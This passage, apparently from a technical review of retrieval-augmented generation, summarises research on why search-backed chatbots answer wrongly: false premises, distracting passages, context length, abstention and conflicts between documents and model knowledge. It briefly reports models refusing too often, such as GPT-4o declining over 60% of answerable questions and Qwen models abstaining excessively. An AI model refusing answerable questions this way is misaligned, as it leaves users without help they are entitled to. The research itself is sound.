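For the false-premise test, the researchers changed one detail in questions about real US and Canadian news and added a sixth option, such as "None of the above". One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. In fact, his father, the civil rights leader, had died. GPT-5 cited a page about the son, gave the son's name and didn't mention the mistake. Better search might not help in such a case, because the page matches the question as written.

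The four chatbots in this test scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same days and 19–70% on the altered ones. Noticing the mistake and choosing the right option were partly separate abilities. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly. The accuracy score doesn't count warnings that came with a wrong answer, though these would still help a user. Each chatbot answered only 100 deliberately altered questions, all in English, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users' mistakes would mislead the chatbots.

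The main accuracy figures are probably higher than users would see, because the test was multiple choice. When the researchers repeated it without answer options for one day in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, but the chatbots ranked in the same order.

Using the BBC as the target also affects the results. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and some companies may respect those restrictions more than others. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 almost never did, and Claude never did. Chatbots could still get full marks by finding the same fact elsewhere, and they usually did, but some failures to find the right source may reflect legal access rather than search quality. On the other hand, the BBC is prominent on the web, and local outlets may be harder to find.

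The breakdown by cause is less certain than the accuracy scores. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. A fixed order of priority settled the rest, and no human checked a sample. The companies don't disclose how their search systems work, so it is hard to tell whether a search failed because the search engine was poor or because the model sent it a poor query. The breakdown also mostly describes the weaker chatbots. Judging by their accuracy scores, GPT-4o mini made about 43% of all the errors and GPT-5 another 21%.

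### Why error counts disagree

Lists of RAG errors differ in what they include. Barnett and colleagues' 2024 list has seven failure points and gives no frequencies. The first is that the answer isn't in the collection, which no search can fix. Leung and colleagues list 16 error types in four stages but leave out faults in the collection, so an outdated document wouldn't appear in their figures. In the news study, where the collection is the whole web, an answer that nobody had published and one that the search missed would both count as finding nothing relevant.

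The shares also depend on how well each part of the system works. Leung and colleagues ran their classifier on several sets of documents, always with Llama 3 8B writing the answers:

| Documents | Errors before generation | Generation errors | Generation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English finance, law and medicine | 560 | 272 | 33% |
| The same, after better splitting and more passages | 246 | 288 | 54% |
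| Chinese finance, law and medicine | 914 | 370 | 29% |
| Wikipedia, in ready-made passages | 289 | 933 | 76% |

The number of generation errors hardly changed between the first two rows, but their share of all errors rose from 33% to 54% because the repairs removed more than half of the others. Using Wikipedia passages also raised the share, since people had already cut them into self-contained paragraphs that answered the questions, and none of the errors came from splitting. But that can't explain the whole difference. The model made generation errors on 19% of the Wikipedia questions and 9% of the English ones in the first row, perhaps because the Wikipedia questions called for longer answers.

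A weak generator also raises the model's share of errors, as in the 500-question pipeline described earlier, which used a small, old model. The news chatbots used much stronger models, which rarely misread a source once they had found it, so a larger share of their errors came from search. Tests with oracle retrieval are the extreme case, because every error is attributed to the model unless the supplied passage is inadequate.

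Leung and colleagues' classifier attributes an error to the generator whenever more than half of the necessary passages reached it. If a question needs three passages and the search misses one, the classifier still records a generation error. This is probably one reason why it attributed 122 of the 377 hand-checked errors to generation, while human readers attributed only 93.

A team comparing two versions of its own system should use the same rule for both when deciding which stage caused an error. It should also count errors per thousand questions at each stage, since a stage's share of the errors can rise just because another stage has improved.

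## Irrelevant passages, and how many passages to supply

A search that finds the right passage usually returns others with it, and these can lead the model to a wrong answer. Supplying more passages raises the chance of including the answer, but also the risk of misleading the model. The harm depends mostly on what the extra passages contain, and those that are on the same topic as the question but lack the answer are usually worse than unrelated ones.

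### How an irrelevant passage changes the answer

A language model uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input. For each token it processes, it scores the earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and draws more information from tokens with larger weights. Because the total is fixed, weight given to other passages leaves less for the passage with the answer.

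Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, worked out what this implies in a simplified model with a single attention step. The passage with the answer has a score below some fixed limit, and each of N distractors gets a random score. If even one distractor scores high enough, the right passage gets too little weight to be useful. If each distractor stays below that level with probability q, all N of them do so with probability q^N, and therefore:

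accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × q^N

Here, a is the accuracy the model would have without using the passage. If a is 0 and q is 0.99, accuracy can't exceed about 90% with 10 distractors or 37% with 100. N counts only passages with a realistic chance of a high score, so a thousand unrelated sentences may matter less than a few close matches. Real models have many layers of attention, and the scores the researchers measured in two open models didn't fit the assumptions exactly.

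In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had to find one fact among 300 short records, such as which castle belongs to a fictional character. Both were always right when the other records were about unrelated objects. When the other records had the same format but named different characters, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and it is based on 36 answers because many calls to the model failed.

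Another experiment's results seem more dramatic but are weaker evidence. A small Gemma model had to find a secret code among 50 other sentences. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 67% when one of those sentences gave a different code in the same words, and to 33% when two did. But nothing in the text showed which code was correct, so guessing among the codes would have scored 50% in the first case and 33% in the second.

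An irrelevant passage can also supply a plausible wrong answer. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) asked a 3-billion-parameter Falcon model which movie has the song "On the Road Again". One passage contained the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. Another described the common misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and the model gave that film as its answer.

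Finally, putting a passage in the prompt suggests that the model should use it. This can stop the model from giving an answer it learned in training, as in Fasolino's test with off-topic passages. In tests by Amiraz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 12.8% of Natural Questions correctly when none of the supplied passages contained the answer. After further training on 800 other questions with distracting passages, it answered 32.0% correctly. Those 800 examples can't have taught it many new facts, so it had probably learned many of these answers already.

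In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern inside Llama 3 8B. They traced how information moved through the model as it produced 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three question sets. When the passages mixed useful and distracting text, the retrieved text tended to dominate the wrong answers, while the question had more influence on the right ones. This is a correlation, and hard questions could cause both the pattern and the errors.

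### Measuring the distracting effect

To measure how distracting a passage is, Amiraz and colleagues give a model a question and one irrelevant passage. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, or to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Then:

distracting effect = 1 − probability of NO-RESPONSE

A score near 0 means the model almost certainly abstains, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers. The test takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't write an answer. The researchers first removed any passage that contained or implied the right answer.

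A passage also gets a high score if the model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would affect all passages for the same question about equally, so the ranking of those passages would still hold. That is reasonable, but it doesn't fully justify their fixed cut-offs, which label a passage "hard" above 0.8 and "weak" below 0.2 for every question.

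They compared passages from real searches with four kinds written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Kind of passage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Uncertain | A wrong answer with a hedge such as "may have been" |
| Negated | A wrong answer described as a misconception |
| Hypothetical | A different answer that holds in another setting, such as ancient Rome |
| Related topic | Facts about something close, such as the birth date of Lincoln's son instead of Lincoln's |

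Irrelevant passages from real searches were among the most distracting, especially after reranking. But for about 48% of questions, another method produced a more distracting passage than the reranked search. Of the generated passages, the uncertain ones distracted most on average and the related-topic ones least. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses generated distractors of this sort to test reasoning models.

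Different models tended to find the same passages distracting. A shorter paper by the same team, *Beyond Relevance* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues), reports correlations of 0.47 to 0.76 between models' scores. Because these correlations compare only rankings, the scores themselves can still differ greatly. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.00 with the small Falcon model and 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B.

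The researchers then tested whether these scores predict wrong answers when the right passage is also in the prompt. They used Natural Questions and averaged over both orders of the two passages:

| Model | Accuracy with the right passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
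| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

One hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The 70-billion-parameter model lost almost as much accuracy as the 8-billion-parameter one. All of these models date from 2024.

### Why a better search can supply worse distractors

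An irrelevant passage ranks highly only if it resembles a relevant one. These similarities, such as the right names and the right topic, can also mislead the language model. A stronger search rejects poor matches, so the irrelevant passages that remain tend to resemble relevant ones more closely. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages were more distracting the higher they ranked, and that adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting on average.

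*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) measured how common distracting passages are. With embedding search, the top ten results contained at least one hard distractor for more than 60% of questions. The better search systems found the right passage more often but also returned more distracting wrong ones.

A stronger search is still the better choice, even though the irrelevant passages it returns are more distracting. Given the top five passages in ranked order, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 68.0% of questions correctly with embedding search and 51.2% with keyword search, because the benefit of the additional relevant passages outweighed the harm from the distracting ones.

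### Random text and text on the topic

Early studies disagreed about whether irrelevant text is always harmful. Shi and colleagues (2023) reported that it easily distracts language models, and Yoran and colleagues (2024) reported that the harm depends on how the text relates to the question. But Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues found in *The Power of Noise* (2024) that adding random documents could improve answers. When the prompt contained four retrieved documents, filling the rest of it with random ones raised accuracy by up to 7 points, a relative gain of 35%. Adding sentences made of random words also helped one model.

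*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with the original models and got similar results. With only the right passage, Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly. Adding ten passages on the same topic lowered this to 37.1%. Adding ten random passages barely changed it (55.9%), and adding 14 random passages raised it to 58.7%.

They then found that much of the benefit came from the test's design. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, and the system cut off every answer after 15. Llama 3 scored only 14.6% with the right passage alone, because most of its outputs were placeholders such as a row of underscores. Adding 12 random documents raised its score to 68.7%, apparently by making the placeholders less common.

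With a clearer prompt and room for 100 tokens, Llama 3 scored 87.0% without random documents and 85.1% with 14 of them. The other four models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Under a different prompt, Qwen 2.5 still gained 2.2 points from the random documents, but the other models didn't. The tests with new prompts always included the right passage. The researchers didn't rerun the experiment with ordinary search results under these prompts, so they haven't directly disproved the 35% gain.

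Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested newer models on whole documents instead of short passages. Each of their 270 questions came with the document that answers it, either alone or with two or four others. The others were either on the same topic or random, and had similar numbers of pages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Right document only | 2 random | 2 on topic | 4 random | 4 on topic |
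|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

On-topic documents did more harm than random ones in four of the six comparisons. The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-5 mini, with both document counts combined. That model's larger gap, 4.1 points, amounts to only 11 questions. The on-topic documents also contained slightly more text, which may explain part of the gap. The pattern from older models probably still holds, but the harm in this test was much smaller than the 19 points that Llama 2 lost.

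### Choosing how many passages to supply

The top four passages include the top three, so raising k can never make the search less likely to return the answer. Each extra passage usually adds less, though, because the search has already ranked the best matches first. Accuracy also depends on how often the model uses the answer once it is in the prompt:

accuracy ≈ share of prompts with the answer × share of those that the model gets right

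Adding a passage helps only while the first share grows by a larger factor than the second one shrinks. Muthyam's 500-question test shows both shares changing. The last column divides exact answers by prompts that contained the answer, which is only approximate because a model can also be right without the passage:

| Passages (k) | Search found the source | Answer in prompt | Exact answers | Exact answers ÷ answer in prompt |
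|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 65% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 64% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 52% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 46% |

Increasing the number of passages from three to four raised the share of prompts that contained the answer by about 4%, but the model's success with those prompts fell by about 18%. Going from two passages to five raised the average response time from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds.

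Distraction probably explains only part of the fall. The model, FLAN-T5-base, could take in only 512 tokens, and the question came after the passages, so truncating a long prompt may have removed the question. Muthyam also mentions truncation as a possible cause. With passages of 140 tokens, exact answers fell to 26.0% at four passages and rose again to 45.4% at five, which distraction alone would not explain. The peak at three passages is therefore weak evidence about models that accept much longer inputs.

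Cuconasu and colleagues looked at supplying larger numbers of passages. With a reranker, the chance of having at least one relevant passage soon levelled off as the number grew, while the share of relevant passages kept falling. They concluded that going beyond about ten passages wasn't worthwhile and used five or ten in their tests.

That advice suits questions that a single passage can answer. Questions that combine several facts need more passages, because one missing passage can make the answer impossible to work out. If a question needs three passages and each has an independent 80% chance of reaching the prompt, all three arrive 51% of the time. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reports this problem on questions about news articles, where the search found at least one needed passage far more often than it found all of them.

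### Position and length

Raising k also changes where the right passage sits in the prompt and makes the prompt longer. Either change can lower accuracy even if the added text isn't distracting.

Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle* (2024) made it well known that models of the time used information best at the beginning or end of the input and worst in the middle. When Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the experiment using Llama 2 with ten random documents, accuracy was 55.9% when the right passage was next to the question, 36.9% when it was in the middle and 33.9% when it was farthest away.

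Cuconasu and colleagues found a much smaller effect with Qwen 2.5 7B and five passages, though their prompts were also shorter. Accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where they placed the right passage among weak distractors. They also found that hard distractors did more harm in the positions the model used best. In real search results, right passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so moving the top results to a better position increases both the benefit of the right passages and the harm from the distractors. Ordering the passages by how well the model used each position gave 70.8% to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a random order.

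To separate length from distraction, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the information needed for a task and the question. In their strictest test, they blocked the model's attention to the filler. The model could then use only the relevant text, as in a short prompt, but its two parts were thousands of positions apart. Llama 3.1 8B still did worse:

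| Task | No filler | 3,750 blocked tokens | 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% | 86.0% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 84.4% | 66.5% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 62.8% | 51.5% | 41.7% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 51.8% | 7.3% |

Du and colleagues suggest that this comes from how models learn about positions during training. Accuracy also fell when they put blank filler before the information and kept the information next to the question, so the distance between the two isn't the only cause.

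Larger models were more robust. With 30,000 blank tokens between the information and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming, 1.0 on the knowledge questions and none on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. Five passages of a hundred words come to less than 1,000 tokens, and with that few, length alone should rarely matter. It matters more for systems that supply dozens of passages or whole documents.

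The *MUDDLE* results suggest that newer models also handle long inputs fairly well. Adding four random documents roughly tripled the prompt's length, to about 360,000 characters, and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points. Length alone may lower accuracy by less, because the content of real documents can also distract the model.

*SagaScale* (2026), a test with questions about full-length novels, found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on longer books, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on long books as on shorter ones. Yet all three answered more accurately when given the whole book than any model did with retrieved passages, even when the model could search repeatedly. If a model handles long inputs well, leaving out something important can hurt its accuracy more than including extra text.

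### Reranking, filtering and training

A reranker helps most when the first search is weak. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests with the top five passages in ranked order, reranking raised accuracy from 51.2% to 59.3% after keyword search, but only from 68.0% to 68.5% after embedding search. The gain after embedding search was larger, from 69.0% to 71.3%, when the best passage was placed last, next to the question. Reranking made almost no difference in Muthyam's system, probably because the reranker used much the same kind of similarity score as the search.

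Rerankers can also rate misleading passages highly. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) mixed conflicting, adversarial and negated passages into search results, and a reranker placed many of them near the top. Replacing one document with such a passage lowered accuracy. The paper therefore proposes a separate filter to detect these problems.

A filter can also discard the right passage, and Ghaffari and colleagues stress that filtering helps only if it keeps the evidence. In their simplified model with q at 0.99, cutting 50 distractors to 5 raises the limit on accuracy from 61% to 95%. If the filter also loses the right passage 10% of the time, the limit is about 86%. With only 10 distractors to start, the limit without a filter is already 90%, so the same filter would lower it to about 86%.

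The model can also do the filtering. Du and colleagues asked it to copy out the relevant text, then gave it only that text and the question in a new prompt. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added 5.6 points when there was no filler, so shortening the prompt doesn't explain the whole gain. With GPT-4o on a harder set of document questions, the gains were about 2 to 4 points. The method needs an extra call to the model and fails if the model copies the wrong text.

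Training can make a model less easily distracted, as in the Yandex result described earlier. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, each with five passages. One version used ordinary reranked search results, and the other used the most distracting passages they could find or generate:

| Questions | No extra training | Trained on ordinary results | Trained on hard distractors |
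|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.3% | 47.0% | 49.4% |
| PopQA | 39.3% | 51.2% | 50.4% |
| TriviaQA | 73.5% | 79.4% | 82.0% |
| WebQA | 40.6% | 48.6% | 51.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training with retrieved passages of either kind. Hard distractors raised scores by up to 2.6 points on three of the sets and slightly lowered the score on PopQA. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model gained more from them, about 7 points on TriviaQA and WebQA. A third of the test prompts were built the same way as the hard training examples, which may have favoured the model trained on those examples.

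The extra gain also came from questions whose passages didn't contain the answer. On Natural Questions, training on hard distractors instead of ordinary results raised accuracy on those questions from 19.9% to 32.0%, but lowered it from 63.2% to 59.8% when a passage contained the answer. The training therefore mainly helped the model answer from memory when the search had failed.

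## Documents that lack the answer, are wrong, or contradict the model

Retrieved passages may not answer the question, or they may answer it wrongly. If the answer is missing from both the passages and the model's parametric knowledge, the model should abstain. A wrong answer is harder to handle, because a false passage can read just like a true one, and the model's parametric knowledge may be the only thing that contradicts it.

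### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the supplied text sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. Text can be on the right topic and still be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend.

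The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, a passage with a false answer can count as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to assign the label. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it needed to settle, answer each one, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. With one worked example in the prompt, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Checking whether the text contained the words of the reference answer agreed with the human labels on 81%, but this method requires already having the answer.

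They then tested five models on the same cases. The models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Withheld | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
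| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Only 52 cases had insufficient context, so one answer shifts those figures by about two percentage points. On HotpotQA, four of the models answered 38% to 60% of questions correctly without sufficient context. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses on yes/no questions. For others, the model already knew the answer or found part of it in the text and filled in the rest from its own knowledge.

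Newer models recognize plainly irrelevant text almost every time. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three small models five irrelevant documents per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 recognized the problem in more than 99% of cases, and GPT-5 nano in 94%. It is harder for models to recognize when a text is related to the question but lacks the answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested this with SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that look answerable but that the supplied paragraph doesn't answer. Frontier models still answered 8.5% to 11.3% of those questions, and open-weight models without extra training answered 29% to 51%.

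In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) edited questions and passages to introduce subtler defects, such as an ambiguity or a contradiction. The best model refused correctly in 73.0% of cases with a single document and 47.4% with several. A refusal counted only if the model gave the right reason, so these scores understate how often the models noticed defects. A high refusal rate can also be misleading. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals in the single-document test, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

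### Whether retrieval discourages abstention

Joren and colleagues found that the 2024 models abstained less often with retrieval. Abstention rates fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that any supplied text may make a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer.

A fall in abstentions isn't harmful in itself. The Gemini figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where 77% of questions had sufficient context. Gemini was right to answer most of those. The wrong answers in the table above are better evidence of a problem, because the text was insufficient in those cases.

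*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports the opposite effect in newer Gemini models. On unanswerable questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 45.0% of the time without retrieval and 87.7% with it. Gemini 3 Flash's abstention rate rose from 3.7% to 71.3%, while it still attempted about 95% of answerable questions. Part of the increase may be a change in how the models declined. Across all models tested, without retrieval, 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions denied the question's premise instead of abstaining, compared with 13.8% with retrieval.

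A model's age doesn't fully explain the effect, since the 2026 over-searching study described earlier found that search reduced correct abstentions. Retrieval can also make models abstain too often, as in Fasolino's off-topic test. In *MuninAI* (2026), excessive abstention made two recent Qwen models do worse with five retrieved abstracts than with none.

### Choosing which questions to answer

A system that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would lose the many correct answers that models give anyway. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. The system withholds an answer when the predicted risk of error is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but get a larger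 share of them right.

On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence gave more accurate answers than using confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose by more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions, and Gemma's rose by over 10% at the strictest settings. On MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions require several facts, Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time overall, and the label did not improve its accuracy.

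The method works with commercial models because it doesn't change the model that writes the answers. But it needs a set of questions with known answers to train the formula, and extra computation to label each question's context.

Training a model to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for a fifth of them. Wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%, and abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2%.

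### When one passage is plausible but false

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether a prompt can make a model abstain when its evidence is wrong. Each question came with five passages, in up to four conditions:

| Condition | Passages | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five slots filled with passages containing the answer | Answer |
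| Degraded | Three such slots and two distracting passages | Answer |
| Missing | Five distracting passages | Abstain |
| Misleading | One passage edited to give a false answer, and four distracting ones | Abstain |

One question is who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". In the misleading condition, the passage about the singer, Tami Lynn, has her name replaced with "Anne Archer" and is otherwise unchanged.

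Three compressed models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Setiawan compared three prompts and two methods that also check the passages against a closed-book answer. The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over models and question sets:

| Method | Missing | Misleading | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
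| Told to abstain if the context is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstains if a confident closed-book answer differs | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstains if a passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The abstention prompt worked almost perfectly when the answer was missing, but the models still answered 41.6% of the misleading questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct. The prompt asked whether the context contained enough information. A passage that names the wrong singer is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so reasoning about sufficiency can't fix this.

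The models also had little other information to draw on, since they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without documents and none of the other passages gave the right answer. A person who had never heard of Tami Lynn would have no reason to doubt the passage either. The test therefore shows a limit on what any prompt can do for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

With the abstention prompt, the models answered 20% of the misleading questions on HotpotQA, compared with 63% on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that the false answer stood out more on HotpotQA because changing one name in a chain of connected facts often creates a visible inconsistency.

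Comparing the passages with a closed-book answer caught more false passages, but the first version of this check also rejected about half of the correct answers that the models gave with supportive passages. When a model's closed-book answer is wrong, the check rejects the document that would have corrected it.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

When a document contradicts a model's closed-book answer, the model can accept a false document and give up a correct answer, or override a true document and keep a wrong one. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both errors on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They paired each question with its source text, both in its original form and with the answer changed by various amounts.

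| Model | Accepted a false document | Overrode a true document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

These models are old. The test also showed that they followed a document less often when its claim was far from their own answer, and when they had given that answer with high probability. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for a particular use, while the source gave 30 mg. It followed an altered document that gave 45 mg but not one that gave 300 mg.

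How often a model follows a false document also depends on how researchers created the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known results that seem to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their own answer 47% of the time when a name in the text had been swapped. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models followed fluent, purpose-written evidence 96% of the time. The 2026 paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

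Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, ran a newer test with passages written in the style of news reports. For 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training cut-offs, each model received either a true passage or one supporting a specific false answer. One prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed. The other told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to use it as the primary basis for its decision:

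| Model | False answers adopted: own judgment | Check, passage first | Correct with a true passage: own judgment | Check, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

The second prompt gave worse results on both measures, although it sounds more careful. A coherent false report passes a check for sufficiency and consistency, and the prompt then favors the passage over the model's memory. When the passages were true, almost all of GPT-5.1's losses were abstentions, so the check also made it reject good evidence. In the news chatbot study described earlier, overriding the evidence caused only 8.2% of errors, but that study used real articles, not planted falsehoods.

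### Why "trust the context" helps with one error and worsens the other

Consider only cases where either the document or the model's own answer is right. Let p be the share in which the document is right, t the rate at which the model follows true documents, and f the rate at which it follows false ones. Ignoring answers that match neither source:

error rate = p × (1 − t) + (1 − p) × f

Telling the model to trust the context raises t, so the model overrides fewer true documents. But the instruction applies to every document, so it usually raises f too. If the model couldn't distinguish true documents from false ones at all, t and f would be equal, and lowering one error rate by a point would raise the other by a point.

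Models can do better if they have some evidence about which source is right. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both followed about 90% of true documents, but Opus followed about half as many false ones as GPT-4o did.

Wu and colleagues used the model's confidence to reduce the number of false documents it accepted. Their system generated one answer with the document and one without it, then ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers generated the same way. It kept the answer generated without the document if that answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from accepting false documents fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all cases, but errors from overriding true ones rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

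The document was right in about half of those cases. At the same rates, the method would stop helping once documents were right in about 75% of conflicts, because the extra overrides would cancel out the gain. Wu and colleagues note that their test contains more false documents than ordinary searches return, so a system with reliable sources might do better without the correction.

The instruction to answer only from the supplied text tells a model to trust the context completely. Lai and Huang went to the other extreme, warning models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and telling them to prioritize their own knowledge. All five models adopted fewer false answers than with the own-judgment prompt, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point.

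That seems to avoid the trade-off, but true passages rarely contradicted the model in the test. GPT-5.1, for example, could already answer 78% of the questions correctly. On 902 questions about events after o4-mini's training cut-off, the same warning lowered that model's accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. It still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, because it had little knowledge that contradicted them.

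A model can also tell the user when a document contradicts what it learned in training. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models false documents about facts the models had already gotten right. Only about a third of the responses to multiple-choice questions mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. On more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

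### Sources that disagree, and sources that are out of date

Setiawan cites an estimate that about 25% of the contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in *MisleadQA*, using 959 multiple-choice questions and six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They also compared false statements with true statements about a different year, place or person from the one in the question. If a question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, the misleading text might correctly give the figure for 2016, or wrongly give that figure for 2015.

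The table shows how often each kind of text led models to the wrong answer it supported, on questions they could answer correctly without documents:

| Supplied text | True, but about something else | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading text alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct text first, then misleading text | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading text first, then correct text | 1.4% | 38.1% |

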